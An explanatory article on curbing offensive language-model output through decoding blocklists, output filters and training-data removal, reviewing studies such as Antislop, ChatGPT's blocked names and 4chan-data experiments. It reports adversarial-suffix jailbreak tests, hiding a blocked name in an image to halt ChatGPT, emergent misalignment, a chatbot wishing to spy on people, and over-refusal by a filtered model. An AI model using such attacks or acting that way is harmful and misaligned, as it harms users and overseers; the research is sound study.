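The best measurements of these methods come from *Antislop*, which studies clichés rather than offensive text. It calls them "slop", meaning words and phrases that language models use far more than people do. In stories, Gemma 3, Google's open 12-billion-parameter model, used the name "Elara" about 85,000 times as often as human writers did. Paech and colleagues built lists of up to 8,000 such patterns and compared ways of suppressing them.

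Their Antislop Sampler uses backtracking with an adjustable strength, s, between 0 and 1. When a listed pattern appears, the software returns to the pattern's first token and lowers its probability:

p(new) = p(old) × 10^(−10s)

After applying the penalty, the software discards any token whose probability is below a chosen fraction of the most likely token's, and samples from the rest. At s = 1, the penalty makes the listed pattern ten billion times less likely, which amounts to a complete ban. Lower values allow exceptions. Suppose "tapestry" is on the list, s is 0.2, and a user asks for an essay on tapestry weaving. After "The art of", the model gives "Tapestry" a probability of 0.99 and the next candidate, "Mural", only 0.0005. The penalty cuts "Tapestry" to 0.0099, but "Mural" is still only about a twentieth as likely. That is below this example's cut-off of a tenth, so the software discards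 "Mural", writes "Tapestry" and ignores that match from then on.

With the strength s set to 0.4, the sampler removed about 90% of the listed phrases from ordinary stories but allowed a phrase when the prompt explicitly asked for it. This setting suits clichés, but a developer who wanted to stop a chatbot from insulting people on request would need a strength close to 1, which would remove the exceptions that keep sentences coherent.

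For the main comparison, Paech and colleagues had Gemma write 1,000 stories with each method, and GPT-5 scored the writing out of 100. The unmodified model scored 67.8. Banning 8,000 patterns by token lowered the score to 28 and filled the stories with repetition, misspellings and incoherent passages. The researchers considered token banning unusable even at 2,000 patterns. Backtracking removed every listed pattern and scored slightly higher than the unmodified model.

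Backtracking cut the number of tokens generated per second by 69% with 1,000 patterns and by 96%, or about 25 times, with 8,000. Paech and colleagues call these worst-case figures, partly because their software generated text in chunks and checked it only after each chunk. A blocklist of insults would probably slow a model much less, because most replies contain no insult to correct. The clichés are on the list because the model uses them constantly, so a story may trigger hundreds of corrections.

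The result for quality is harder to extend to harmful text. Blocking "Elara" works if the model writes "Nadia" instead, because any other name will do, but a model blocked from writing "idiot" can still insult the user with "fool", even though the software has removed every listed word. New clichés also emerged once the first set was gone, so the researchers' system runs a second round to find and ban them. They also cite earlier work on machine translation in which models produced slightly different spellings or closely related forms of banned words. A blocklist can therefore miss substitutes even when no user is trying to defeat it, and a user who is trying can ask for a paraphrase. Paech and colleagues leave the suppression of toxic text to future work.

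One way to catch paraphrases of blocked phrases is to backtrack based on what the text means. *Antislop* describes an earlier method that trains a model to produce a special reset token when its text becomes unsafe, after which the software goes back and tries the sentence again. This method needs no list of blocked phrases, but it does require training, and the model can miss unsafe text or flag safe text.

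### Training the blocklist into the model

To avoid the loss of speed, Paech and colleagues also used the sampler's corrections as training data. Their method, Final Token Preference Optimization (FTPO), changes the weights so that the model rarely starts a listed phrase. Each training example has a text that stops just before the phrase, the "rejected" token that would have begun it, and several "chosen" tokens that would also make sense there. After "Once upon a time, Princess", the rejected token might be "Elara" and the chosen ones "Nadia" and "Freya".

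Let Δ be the logit of a chosen token minus the logit of the rejected one. The loss for that pair is

ln(1 + e^(m − Δ))

where m is a margin, normally 2. The loss gets smaller as the chosen token pulls ahead, and the training gives the pair less and less weight until, at a lead of m, it ignores the pair altogether. In the three-word example, "friend" starts with Δ = ln(0.1/0.6), or about −1.8. Training would push until Δ reached 2, at which point "friend" would be about 7.4 times as likely as "idiot". Two further terms penalise changes in the logits compared with the original model. The penalty is lenient for the chosen and rejected tokens and strict for the rest of the vocabulary.

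The researchers compared FTPO with direct preference optimization (DPO), a widely used method that trains on pairs of better and worse outputs, using the same corrections for both. Diversity is a combined score for vocabulary variety, with the original model set at 100.

| Training | Patterns on the list | Listed patterns removed | Writing quality | Diversity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 0% | 67.8 | 100 |
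| FTPO | 2,000 | 92% | 68.9 | 101 |
| FTPO | 8,000 | 83% | 67.5 | 95 |
| DPO | 2,000 | 82% | 63.0 | 91 |
| DPO | 8,000 | 81% | 54.6 | 74 |

FTPO runs at full speed but, unlike backtracking, does not guarantee that the listed patterns are removed, and between 8% and 17% of them survived. Its success depends heavily on when training stops. When Paech and colleagues raised the margin to 16, so that training almost never stopped on a pair, the model used 98% fewer listed patterns, but its writing score fell to 19.6 and it started repeating single words. FTPO also worked less well on the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.3, which was prone to repetition after this kind of training. The researchers had to restrict training to the model's final layer, which removed only 66% of the listed patterns.

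To use FTPO against insults, the developer would first have to remove insults from the chosen tokens, probably with a harm classifier. The sampler accepts any likely enough alternative as a chosen token, and after "Hello, you old" that would include "fool". Without this step, training would make "fool" more likely, just as blocking "idiot" does.

### The Scunthorpe problem

Blocklists are much older than chatbots. Their best-known failure came in April 1996, when a profanity filter at the internet provider AOL stopped people in the English town of Scunthorpe from opening accounts because the town's name contains an obscene word. Engineers now call this kind of error the Scunthorpe problem. Residents of Penistone and Clitheroe have had similar trouble.

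Replacing words automatically can do more harm than blocking them. In 2001, Yahoo's email service replaced certain programming terms with harmless ones as a security measure, changing "eval" to "review". It also made the change inside longer words, so "medieval" became "medireview".

Counting a match only when no letter comes directly before or after it prevents most errors of this sort. The Antislop software does this, so a ban on "cat" does not block "cation". But a ban on "idiot" then does not block "idiots" or "idiotic" either, so the developer has to list each form. Languages that join words together, such as German, need even longer lists.

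Matching only whole words doesn't help when a blocked word also has an innocent meaning. In 2006 a man in Manchester found that his emails to the council about a planning application had not arrived, because they mentioned the erection of a building. In 2021 Facebook apologised for penalising users who had written about Plymouth Hoe, a landmark in Devon. Developers can add such phrases to a list of exceptions, but usually only after somebody complains. Some people change their wording instead. In October 2026 the games publisher Chaosium said it would rename a god from the Cthulhu Mythos, largely because automatic filters flagged part of the old name as a racial slur.

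Chatbot filters can make the same errors. An email filter acts on text that somebody has already written, while a filter on a chatbot's output can make the model reword its answer. A user who asks about Scunthorpe might then get a fluent answer about "a steel town in Lincolnshire", with no sign that anything was blocked. A test that counted only refusals would miss this problem.

### The names that stopped ChatGPT

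In late November 2024, users of OpenAI's ChatGPT found that it stopped with an error message whenever the name "David Mayer" came up. Ars Technica's *Certain names make ChatGPT grind to a halt, and we know why* (2024) listed five more names with the same effect: Brian Hood, Jonathan Turley, Jonathan Zittrain, David Faber and Guido Scorza. The names did not trigger the error for programmers who used OpenAI's models directly, which is strong evidence that the block was in the software around the model.

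Zittrain, a law professor at Harvard, wrote in an essay in the Berkman Klein Center's *Possibilities & Perils in the Digital Space* (2025) that ChatGPT would stop slightly before, during or after his name and say "I'm unable to produce a response". It carried on normally if it included his middle initial, or if he asked it to write "banana" in place of his name. The timing of the stops is consistent with a separate program checking the text as it was sent to the screen. Checking each reply in full before showing it would avoid the visible break but make every user wait. 404 Media's *Not Just 'David Mayer'* reported that typing "David Mayer" anywhere in a message also ended the chat, so the software may have checked the user's text as well.

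The reasons are clearer for some names than for others. Hood, an Australian mayor, had threatened to sue after ChatGPT falsely stated that he had been to prison for bribery; he was the whistleblower in the case. Turley, another law professor, had written about a sexual harassment allegation that ChatGPT invented. Ars Technica inferred that complaints like these explained the whole list, and Techdirt's *The Curious Case Of ChatGPT’s Banned Names* objected that this was speculation. OpenAI later told Zittrain that it blocked a tiny number of names, either because of privacy requests or because the model persistently made things up about the person. Zittrain had never complained; the company added his name after checking, in about 2023, what ChatGPT wrote about a few professors. One of OpenAI's tools blocked "David Mayer" by mistake, and the company removed the block within days.

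Zittrain argues that model output is so unpredictable that only a coarse filter can reliably remove a particular word. But the harm in these cases came from false statements, and OpenAI blocked names, so the filter stopped true statements about Hood along with false ones. It also affected everyone who shared a blocked name. In Ars Technica's example, a teacher with a pupil called David Mayer could not have used ChatGPT to sort a class list. Programs that used the models directly did not have the filter's protection.

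The block also let outsiders interrupt other people's chats. Riley Goodside, an engineer at Scale AI, hid "David Mayer" in faint lettering in a picture of an equation, and ChatGPT stopped when it processed the image. Ars Technica pointed out that a website could include a blocked name in its text to keep ChatGPT from reading the page.

OpenAI had added the filter as a patch in early 2023 and told Zittrain it planned to build something more refined. In April 2025, MRC Free Speech America (2025), an American advocacy group, asked ChatGPT "Who is Jonathan Turley?" and repeatedly got the same error message.

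## Removing offensive training data

OpenAI's filter kept certain names off the screen, but the model behind it could still generate them. Removing training data is an attempt to stop a model from learning the unwanted text at all. It takes three steps:

1. Trace the bad output to the training text behind it. The developer can search the training data for the same words, run a harm classifier over it, or estimate which training examples influenced the output most.
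2. Choose how much to delete: whole documents, passages or single tokens.
3. Train a model on what is left.

### Tracing an output to its source

Text search works best when the model has copied text from its training data. Perez and colleagues searched Gopher's training data for a joke the chatbot had told, about a dyslexic man who walks into a bra, and found it 546 times.

Finding every copy is hard. The chatbot also told a version in which the dyslexic person is an agnostic insomniac, so a search for one exact wording would miss the other. The researchers' general search for copied text ignored capitals and missing punctuation, but it looked for runs of 13 words, and the short version of the joke has seven. Searching for shorter runs finds more copies but also more coincidental matches, since unrelated documents often share a few ordinary words. Missing even one copy can matter, because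 in 821 of the 1,709 replies that shared a run of 13 words with the training data, the shared passage occurred only once in that data.

Many offensive replies have no single source in the training data. The chatbot told one user "you're an idiot, because you are asking an AI". Gopher probably learned to build that sentence from many insults and explanations, none of which contained it. The chatbot also said it would like to be invisible so that it could spy on people, a reply that is even harder to trace. Its likely sources include thousands of harmless conversations about superpowers, and no developer would want to delete them all.

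Developers can run a harm classifier over the whole training corpus and delete any text that scores above a threshold, without starting from a particular model output. This removes insults in wordings that nobody thought to search for, but it misses text that doesn't look harmful by itself.

Influence estimates can also find training text that looks harmless, because they rank examples by their effect on the model. Let φ be a measure of the bad behaviour, such as the log-probability of an insult, and let ℓ(z) be the loss on a training example z. The gradients ∇φ and ∇ℓ(z) list how fast each of these changes as each weight changes. Giving z slightly more weight in training would then change φ at a rate of about

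−(∇φ)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇ℓ(z)

where H describes how the total training loss curves around the finished model. H has an entry for every pair of weights, so for a large model researchers either approximate it or leave it out. Without H, the formula simply compares two directions. Suppose a model had only two weights, and the insult would become more likely if the first rose by 1 and the second by 2. Learning document A would raise them by 2 and 3. Learning document B would raise the first by 2 and lower the second by 1. Multiplying the matching entries and adding them gives 1×2 + 2×3 = 8 for A and 1×2 − 2×1 = 0 for B, so A is the one to delete.

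*LoRIF* (2026) describes such an example in the training data of OLMo-3-7B, which is public. In it, a user asks for a discriminatory monologue, presented as fiction from an alternate reality, and the response adds a disclaimer and then complies. Two influence methods ranked this example first for many test outputs, while a search for similar text did not retrieve it. Sometimes the source is a whole dataset. According to the LessWrong post *where do llm values come from*, Anthropic reported in 2025 that certain datasets had led Claude to make up information drawn from fictional scenarios about misaligned AI.

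### Why the repair reaches only later models

Deleting an offensive joke from the training data does not change a model that has already been trained on it. Each document changed the model's weights during training, and each later update started from the weights that earlier updates had produced.

Retraining a model without the offending examples takes longer if they were in the pretraining data, because the developer has to start from scratch. If they were in the data for a later stage, such as instruction tuning, the developer can restore a copy of the model saved before that stage and repeat the training from there.

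Unlearning is meant to avoid this wait by training the finished model further, with an algorithm designed to suppress a chosen capability or piece of knowledge. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, an assessment guided by more than 100 experts, treats unlearning and data removal as separate safeguards. It describes unlearning as more targeted but warns that current algorithms can be fragile and can damage other capabilities. Unlike a model that never saw a text, an unlearned model may still hold traces of it that further training can bring back.

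### A comparison of filters from 2021

Ngo, Raterink and colleagues (2021), in *Mitigating harm in language models with conditional-likelihood filtration*, looked for a filter that could catch hateful documents containing no obviously hateful words. The researchers, at the AI company Cohere, had 366 gigabytes of web text. They wrote a set of "trigger phrases", short statements of racist, jingoistic or otherwise hateful views, and scored each document in three steps:

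1. Take an excerpt from the beginning of the document and add a trigger phrase to the end, for a total of no more than 384 tokens.
2. Have a language model with 1.5 billion parameters, trained on the unfiltered text, compute the probability of the phrase given the excerpt.
3. Repeat this for every phrase and keep the highest score.

A racist slogan is much more likely to follow a white supremacist essay than a recipe, so documents with high scores are likely to express similar views to the slogan. The method needs a fairly capable model, since models with 128 and 355 million parameters did not reliably find the right documents. It also scores a long web page based on its opening.

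Ngo and colleagues then compared four models, each with 355 million parameters. They trained the first on unfiltered text and the second on text without documents containing blocklisted words. For the third, they took a model trained on blocklist-filtered text and trained it for another 30,000 steps on text that had passed both the blocklist and the trigger-phrase filter. They trained the fourth only on this doubly filtered text, which was 3.7% smaller than the original corpus.

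Perspective API scored the toxicity of 5,000 texts from each model. Both models trained on the doubly filtered text had lower maximum toxicity than the other two. The third model's result suggests that some of this benefit is available without retraining from scratch.

The unfiltered model scored best on two standard language modelling tests, including LAMBADA, in which a model predicts the last word of a passage. The doubly filtered models beat the blocklist-filtered one despite training on less text. Ngo and colleagues took this as a sign that the second filter improves the quality of the corpus. They may be right, but with only one model of each kind, the difference could also be due to chance.

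The researchers suspected that the filtered models scored lower because the tests contained hateful text. In one test, 2.3% of the examples included a blocklisted word. A follow-up on the other test, LAMBADA, counts against this explanation. A small model trained on unfiltered text scored 48.97%, and a matching blocklist-filtered model scored 46.15%. After the researchers removed the test examples with blocklisted words, the scores were 48.89% and 46.17%. The gap barely changed, so the filter had reduced the model's general language skill somewhat.

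### Setting the threshold

Every filter that scores text needs a threshold for deciding what to delete. A stricter threshold catches more of the offensive text but also deletes more useful text. Recall is the share of offensive text that the filter catches, and precision is the share of deleted text that is offensive.

Precision is hard to achieve because offensive documents are rare. The researchers proposed deleting the top tenth of the trigger-phrase ranking. Eleven evaluators at Cohere labelled samples from that tenth and from the rest.

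| | Proposed for deletion | Proposed to keep |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful | 9.43% | 0.66% |
| Reporting on hateful views or arguing against them | 5.86% | 0.80% |
| Harmless | 83.16% | 92.66% |
| Unreadable or not in English | 1.55% | 5.88% |

Documents in the first column were 14 times as likely to be harmful as those in the second, so the ranking is informative. But if a developer had a million documents with these proportions, deleting the top 100,000 would remove 9,430 harmful documents and 83,160 harmless ones. It would remove about 61% of the harmful documents and leave 5,940 behind.

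The remaining 5,940 harmful documents are scattered among 900,000 documents, or about one in 150, compared with one in 11 in the part already deleted. Deleting further down the ranking therefore tends to remove more useful text for each harmful document it catches. Ngo and colleagues stopped well short of deleting the top tenth to limit the loss of harmless text.

A filter for hateful views tends to remove pages that quote such views to condemn them, and blocklists remove a disproportionate amount of text about minority groups. To avoid losing this text, some researchers keep doubtful text and label it.

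The right filter threshold depends on the kind of output the developer wants to prevent. To keep a private phone number out of a model's replies, a developer may need to find every copy, and can accept many false alarms because the deletions are tiny. For general rudeness, missing a few thousand documents will make little difference, and deleting a tenth of the corpus would be hard to justify.

### Deleting tokens instead of documents

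A document filter has to keep or remove a whole page, even if the page has one bad sentence and fifty good ones. Deleting smaller pieces should catch more of the bad text for the same loss of good text. Rathi and Radford (2026) tested this idea in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* by trying to remove medical knowledge while preserving related subjects, especially biology. They used medicine as a stand-in for dangerous knowledge because their models were too small to have any.

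The corpus was a collection of educational web pages. A document classifier marked 18% of the pages as medical, but only half the tokens on those pages were about medicine, so deleting the pages would have discarded the other half too. It would also have left medical text on many other pages, since only about 23% of all pages contained no medical tokens.

To label single tokens, Rathi and Radford first used a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks down a language model's internal activity into thousands of features, many of them tied to a recognisable topic. They picked out 600 medical features, labelled tokens that strongly activated at least two of them, and extended the label to neighbouring tokens with weaker signs of medical content. Running this over a whole corpus would take too much compute, so they used the labels to train a much smaller classifier. It processes text in both directions,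 because a word like "virus" may be a medical or a computing term depending on the words on either side. About 11% of its labels disagreed with the autoencoder's.

They then tried two ways of filtering. In loss masking, a medical token stays in the input as context for later words, but training ignores how well the model predicted it. Token removal also ignores that prediction, and replaces the token in the input with a meaningless placeholder. They trained models of 61 million to 1.8 billion parameters on each kind of filtered text and compared them with models trained on the unfiltered text.

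The largest model trained with token removal predicted medical text only as well as an unfiltered model trained with about a 7,000th of the computing power. For document filtering, the figure was about a 30th. An unfiltered model trained with a 7,000th of the computing power would be smaller than any in the series, so that figure appears to be extrapolated. The ranking of the methods is more certain, since token filtering beat document filtering at every size. Both methods became more effective as the models grew.

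On two sets of medical exam questions, the filtered models did about as well as guessing. Their scores in subjects outside biology and medicine did not fall noticeably, and token filtering lowered biology scores slightly. The filtered models still answered medical questions. When asked how adults get botulism, one listed bullying, peer pressure and social media as causes. A developer who removes a subject therefore also has to train the model to decline questions about it. When Rathi and Radford trained the models to do this, the token-filtered model refused medical questions twice as often as the unfiltered model, with no notable rise in refusals of ordinary requests. The document-filtered model refused ordinary requests almost as often as medical ones.

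The researchers also varied the filtering threshold, deleting between 3% and 50% of tokens when training models of 521 million parameters. For the same loss of medical knowledge, token filtering consistently did less damage to knowledge of biology. Heavier filtering made the models worse at everything, but larger models coped better because they could learn the useful subjects from the text that remained. A developer with a poor classifier and a large computing budget can therefore delete aggressively and train a bigger model. Without that adjustment, even a small increase in labelling errors, which the researchers introduced by flipping labels at random, made the filter much less effective.

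Timing mattered as well. Models that saw unfiltered text for the first 40% of training lost about nine tenths of the benefit.

Finally, Rathi and Radford compared filtering with RMU, an unlearning method that scrambles a finished model's internal representation of a subject. They trained each model on medical text until it predicted such text as well as the unfiltered model did, as someone trying to restore the knowledge might. At 1.8 billion parameters, the model with token removal needed 13 times as much text as the unlearned model, and the document-filtered model needed 1.5 times as much as the unlearned model.

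Medicine is well suited to data filtering because it has its own vocabulary and facts. Rathi and Radford expect their results to extend to filtering for a model's character. They note, however, that a model trained without toxic text has still seen nearly all the words in an insult, used in other ways, whereas a model trained without medical text has never seen most medical terms.

### Deleting the examples behind a behaviour

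The most direct way to test whether a developer has traced a behaviour to the right training examples is to delete those examples, retrain the model and compare it with one retrained after deleting the same number at random. Most such tests since 2025 have involved fine-tuning, the further training of an existing model on a smaller dataset, because repeating it takes little compute.

Ordinary fine-tuning can make a model easier to trick into harmful replies, even if no training example looks harmful. In *Follow the Gradient*, Reddy, Abbas and colleagues (2026) searched for the examples that cause this in Tulu 3, a widely used collection of 939,343 training examples. They compared each example's gradient with those of 43,469 unsafe responses from another dataset, and deleted the 20% of examples whose gradients matched best. Computing the gradients took about an hour on eight high-end processors.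 For comparison, they also deleted the 20% that a judge model rated least safe.

They then fine-tuned three small models and attacked them with harmful requests, each followed by a string of characters chosen to make the model comply. The table shows how often the attack succeeded.

| Model | All examples | Judge's 20% deleted | Best-matching 20% deleted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 1.7B | 47.7% | 47.3% | 37% |
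| Llama 3.2 1B | 38% | 39% | 30% |
| Olmo 2 1B | 48% | 46% | 41% |

Deleting examples by gradient worked better than deleting them at random or by content, and deleting by content achieved almost nothing. The examples that the gradient method removed more often than others included mathematics solutions with Python error messages and simple requests to write a function. Reddy and colleagues suggest that very direct answers may teach a model to comply immediately, though they call the pattern only suggestive. The improvement was limited, since at least 30% of the attacks still worked.

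In *The Unequal Influence of Bad Advice*, Paulo, Jaburi and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned OLMo 3 7B on 5,900 examples, all of them bad career advice. This made the model give harmful answers to other questions about 45% of the time. Researchers call this spread to unrelated topics emergent misalignment. Deleting the most influential 20% of the examples lowered the rate to about 40%. Deleting a random 20% barely changed it, and deleting the least influential 20% raised it to almost 55%.

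The influence scores identified the worst examples, but deleting over a thousand of them removed only about a ninth of the problem. This is because training on just 5% of the examples was enough to produce roughly the full effect, so the examples left after a partial deletion can still cause the behaviour. The most influential examples also differed between models, and scores computed for one model worked less well as a filter for another.

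Masud and Parvez (2026) found a much larger effect in *TAME* when they removed individual tokens from the training loss. They scored each token in a set of bad medical advice by how much fine-tuning had raised its probability. Then they fine-tuned a fresh one-billion-parameter model, ignoring the loss on the top-scoring 40% of tokens. Harmful answers to non-medical questions fell from 8.6% to 0.4%, while ignoring a random 40% left them at 8.0%. Many of the top-scoring tokens expressed certainty, such as "completely", "perfectly" and "safe", and few were medical. The result comes from one training run per condition on very small models. The chosen tokens were also harder to predict than average, so masking them removed more of the training signal than masking random ones.

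As *Where Did It Go Wrong?* (2025) explains, nobody knows which examples in a real corpus cause a bad output, so researchers add known bad examples and check whether a method finds them. *Which Rollout Taught It That?* (2026) did this with reinforcement learning, by rewarding a model for answering one nonsense word with another. In an experiment with three training runs, leaving out the rewarded samples reduced the behaviour by between 0.15 and 0.35 on the study's scale, while leaving out random samples had no effect. This shows that deletion can work if the developer already knows what to delete.

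*data filtering works a lot worse than you would expect*, a post on the AI Alignment Forum, describes an attempt to remove habits that OLMo-3 7B had acquired in fine-tuning. The researchers used judge models, influence estimates and several other methods to choose which training documents to delete, but for most habits none did better than random deletion. Deleting 10% of the data did not make the model say "Your feelings are valid" any less often, even though fewer than 0.2% of the documents contained both "valid" and either "feeling" or "concern". The same methods did work on bad examples that the researchers had planted in harmless data.

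Deleting documents may not remove an offensive habit, probably because many kinds of text teach it. The researchers could reproduce most of the model's general assistant-like behaviour by training on a narrow part of the data. An offensive but polite phrase of comfort may therefore come from learning to be an assistant at all, rather than from a small set of documents. Tests that plant offensive text in the training data and then delete it probably make deletion look more effective than it would be against such a habit.

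Removing data has worked for some unplanted behaviours, though. Goodfire's *Probe-Based Data Attribution* examines OLMo 2 7B, which began to comply with certain harmful requests after training on pairs of better and worse replies. Deleting the pairs that the method flagged and retraining the model reduced the behaviour significantly. Refusal was also the exception in the Alignment Forum experiment. Whether a model refuses may depend on a smaller, more easily identified set of examples than its tone does.

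### What developers filter now

Most leading AI companies use basic data filtering as part of their safety work, according to Rathi and Radford, who cite reports on models from OpenAI, Google and Meta. None of these companies relies on it alone. Reflection's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), for example, describes how the company curated the 23.8 trillion tokens used to pretrain its model Beam, and describes a separate programme of safety training. The finished model refuses or redirects 88.9% of harmful requests and complies with 81.5% of harmless ones. These figures measure the whole process, so they don't isolate the effect of data curation.

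Filtering a corpus of that size can take little computing power compared with training. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) cites a multi-stage filter that used less than 1% of the computing power needed to train the model. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* still lists cost among the obstacles, along with filtering errors, the many languages of the web, cultural bias in judgements about content, and the fact that the same text can be harmful in one context and useful in another.

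Data removal has worked best against dangerous knowledge. Researchers trained models with 6.9 billion parameters on data without text relevant to biological weapons. The models still resisted learning the missing material after 10,000 steps of further training on 300 million tokens of it, as *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) recounts. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) puts the resistance at more than ten times that of safeguards added after training. This matters most for open-weight models, which anyone can download and alter, because users can switch off a blocklist but cannot easily add knowledge that the model never had.

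Removing offensive text from the training data does not stop users from supplying it in the prompt. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) warns that a filtered model can still use dangerous information that it gets through a search tool. Similarly, a user could paste in a page of insults and ask for more.

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* concludes that filtering seems to work better against broad domains of knowledge than against narrower behaviours. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* similarly reports that removing whole fields of science can produce lasting safeguards, while filtering for toxicity or for compliance with harmful requests has not. This is compatible with the lower toxicity that Ngo and colleagues measured, because a filter can make insults rarer without preventing the model from learning them again. Growing a dangerous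 virus requires particular facts, which mostly appear in texts that a classifier can recognise. An insult requires a few common words and a sense of what people dislike hearing, both of which a model can learn from novels, news reports and advice on politeness.

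## Whether a model must see offensive text to avoid producing it

The case for deleting offensive training text rests on three claims:

1. A language model imitates its training data.
2. Offensive text in the data therefore makes the model's output more offensive.
3. Deleting that text therefore repairs the model.

Pretraining rewards a model for predicting whatever text comes next, so a model trained on toxic documents will learn some of the structure of toxic language, as Welbl and colleagues at DeepMind explained in *Challenges in Detoxifying Language Models* (2021). The paper cites an estimate that 4.3% of the documents used to train GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 model, were toxic. *Adding Instructions during Pretraining* (2023) reports a similar share, 4.14%, for another corpus. The share was 18% in one collection of books and under 1% in Wikipedia, so a toxicity filter removes far more of some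 kinds of writing than of others.

Good evidence supports the second claim too. *A Pretrainer's Guide to Training Data* (2023) reports that a model generated less toxic text after its developers filtered toxic documents out of the training data. But filtering out low-quality documents made the model generate more toxic text, which surprised the researchers. Quality filters may favour books, which would fit the figures above.

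The third claim doesn't follow from the other two, because a model can compose insults from harmless text. *Detoxification for LLM* (2026) used a model to rewrite the toxic passages in a corpus. With GPT2-XL, this reduced toxicity probability from 0.42 to 0.18, a large improvement but still well above zero.

Deleting offensive text from the training data may also weaken a model's ability to recognise such text, which developers need. A chatbot that helps a user soften an angry email has to identify the insulting phrases in it. An instruction to "be respectful" works only if the model connects those words with the right kinds of text. Critics of filtering therefore argue that a model must represent offence to avoid it. They claim that exposure to offensive text improves recognition, and that better recognition makes avoidance easier.

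The first part has more support. In *A Pretrainer's Guide*, the toxicity filter that reduced toxic output also made the model worse at identifying toxicity. Testing the second part would require repairing models after pretraining and comparing the results.

### Adding 4chan to the training data

Li, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models*, ran such an experiment with Olmo-1B, an open model with about a billion parameters. They trained versions of it from scratch on the same 20 billion or so tokens of C4, a filtered collection of web pages, and added different amounts of text from 4chan, an anonymous forum notorious for racist and obscene messages. The proportion of 4chan posts ranged from 0% to 25% in steps of five percentage points, and they trained two models for each proportion.

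Models trained on more 4chan data were steadily better at judging whether a text was toxic. Their general knowledge hardly changed. On MMLU, a multiple-choice test where guessing would score 25%, accuracy was 31.2% with no 4chan data, 32.8% when 4chan made up 20% of the training data, and 31.4% when it made up 25%.

The researchers also tested whether toxic text could be detected from the models' internal activity. When a model processes a text, each of its components produces a list of numbers. A simple classifier called a probe can learn to separate toxic from harmless texts using only those numbers. On average, probes were about one percentage point more accurate in the model with 25% 4chan data than in the model with none. The gain was larger among the most accurate probes, and the model with 4chan data had more components that gave very accurate probes.

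Accurate probes help with activation steering, a repair that changes a model's internal numbers while it generates text. The developer finds the direction in which toxic and harmless texts differ, then pushes the numbers the other way. This does damage if the direction for toxicity overlaps with the direction for something harmless. Li and colleagues call the overlap entanglement and define it for feature i as

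Eᵢ = max |vᵢ · vⱼ|, over every other feature j

where each v is a direction of length 1. Suppose toxicity and slang have an overlap of 0.9. Pushing the model 10 units away from toxicity would then also push it 9 units away from slang. With an overlap of 0.2, it would move only 2 units.

In a small model trained on artificial sequences, the rarest sequences had the most entangled directions. Adding more examples of them lowered their entanglement to about the average. The researchers suggest that the same happens with toxicity in a real model. Their evidence is indirect, because in Olmo they measured the accuracy of the probes, not the entanglement itself.

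They then applied several repairs and had the models continue 3,000 prompts each from ToxiGen, which has toxic and harmless texts about minority groups, and RealToxicityPrompts. Perspective API scored the continuations for toxicity, here on a scale from 0 to 100. The last column gives the loss on ordinary web text, where a higher number means a worse language model. In each cell, the first figure is for the model with no 4chan data and the second for the model with 10%.

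| Repair | ToxiGen | RealToxicityPrompts | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 41.4 / 49.5 | 31.2 / 46.1 | 2.60 / 2.62 |
| Instruction to be respectful | 32.1 / 29.1 | 31.0 / 24.8 | 2.62 / 2.62 |
| Direct preference optimization | 38.9 / 27.5 | 29.7 / 13.0 | 2.71 / 2.73 |
| Weak steering | 36.3 / 16.3 | 24.8 / 20.1 | 2.63 / 2.65 |
| Medium steering | 28.3 / 8.2 | 20.4 / 14.3 | 2.72 / 2.85 |
| Strong steering | 19.8 / 2.6 | 13.3 / 7.1 | 2.88 / 3.23 |

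Without a repair, the model trained with 4chan data was better at recognising toxicity than its counterpart trained without it, but was also more toxic, so recognition alone doesn't make a model avoid offence. With any of the repairs in the table, it became less toxic than its counterpart. Supervised fine-tuning on ordinary instructions, which the table leaves out, made much less difference.

Adding more toxic data stopped helping at about 10%. Beyond that, toxicity under steering rose again, although it stayed below that of the steered model trained with no 4chan data. Direct preference optimization gave similar results at 10% and 15% and worse ones at 20%. Li and colleagues advise developers to find the best proportion for their own models by experiment. Ten per cent is more than twice the share of toxic text that the earlier studies found in ordinary corpora. Most developers have to decide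 whether to delete the toxic text they already have. This experiment is only indirect evidence on that decision because it started with an already filtered corpus.

The steering results look better than they are, because steering damaged the model trained with 4chan data more than the one trained without it. Strong steering raised its perplexity from about 14 to about 25 (a loss of 3.23). It is fairer to compare settings with similar losses. Medium steering with 4chan data (2.85) and strong steering without it (2.88) gave almost the same toxicity on RealToxicityPrompts, 14.3 and 13.3. On ToxiGen, the model trained with 4chan data still did much better, perhaps partly because the researchers had trained their probes on ToxiGen texts. The result for direct preference optimization is more convincing, because toxicity on RealToxicityPrompts was less than half as high with 4chan data as without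 it, at almost the same loss.

### Keeping offensive text without teaching the model to write it

The unrepaired models became more toxic because Li and colleagues had trained them to predict 4chan posts. In *Teaching Models to Understand (but not Generate) High-risk Data*, Wang, Finlayson and colleagues (2025) tried to get the improvement in recognition without making the models more toxic. Their method, SLUNG (Selective Loss to Understand but Not Generate), keeps offensive tokens in the training text but changes how the model learns from them. The masked version ignores the loss on those tokens, and the unlikelihood version penalises the model for giving them a high probability.

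In both versions, the model still learns to predict the harmless tokens that follow. Suppose a discussion contains an insult, followed by the comment "That was uncalled for, please delete it." The insult helps the model predict the comment, so the model learns to represent the insult better without being trained to write one.

Wang and colleagues started from a nearly finished OLMo 1B, whose training data had been strictly filtered for toxicity. For the last four billion tokens of training, they mixed in 212 million tokens from Reddit documents that had failed that filter. A classifier scored each sentence, dividing the Reddit text into 97 million harmless tokens, 81 million possibly toxic ones and 34 million definitely toxic ones. In the masked version, the loss excluded all the possibly and definitely toxic tokens. The unlikelihood version penalised only the definitely toxic tokens, because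 penalising the possibly toxic ones had slightly harmed the model.

For comparison, the researchers trained one model on all the Reddit text in the ordinary way and another on only its harmless sentences, and they also tested the original OLMo. They measured toxic output on 2,000 prompts and trained probes on the models' internal representations to measure how well the models recognized toxic text.

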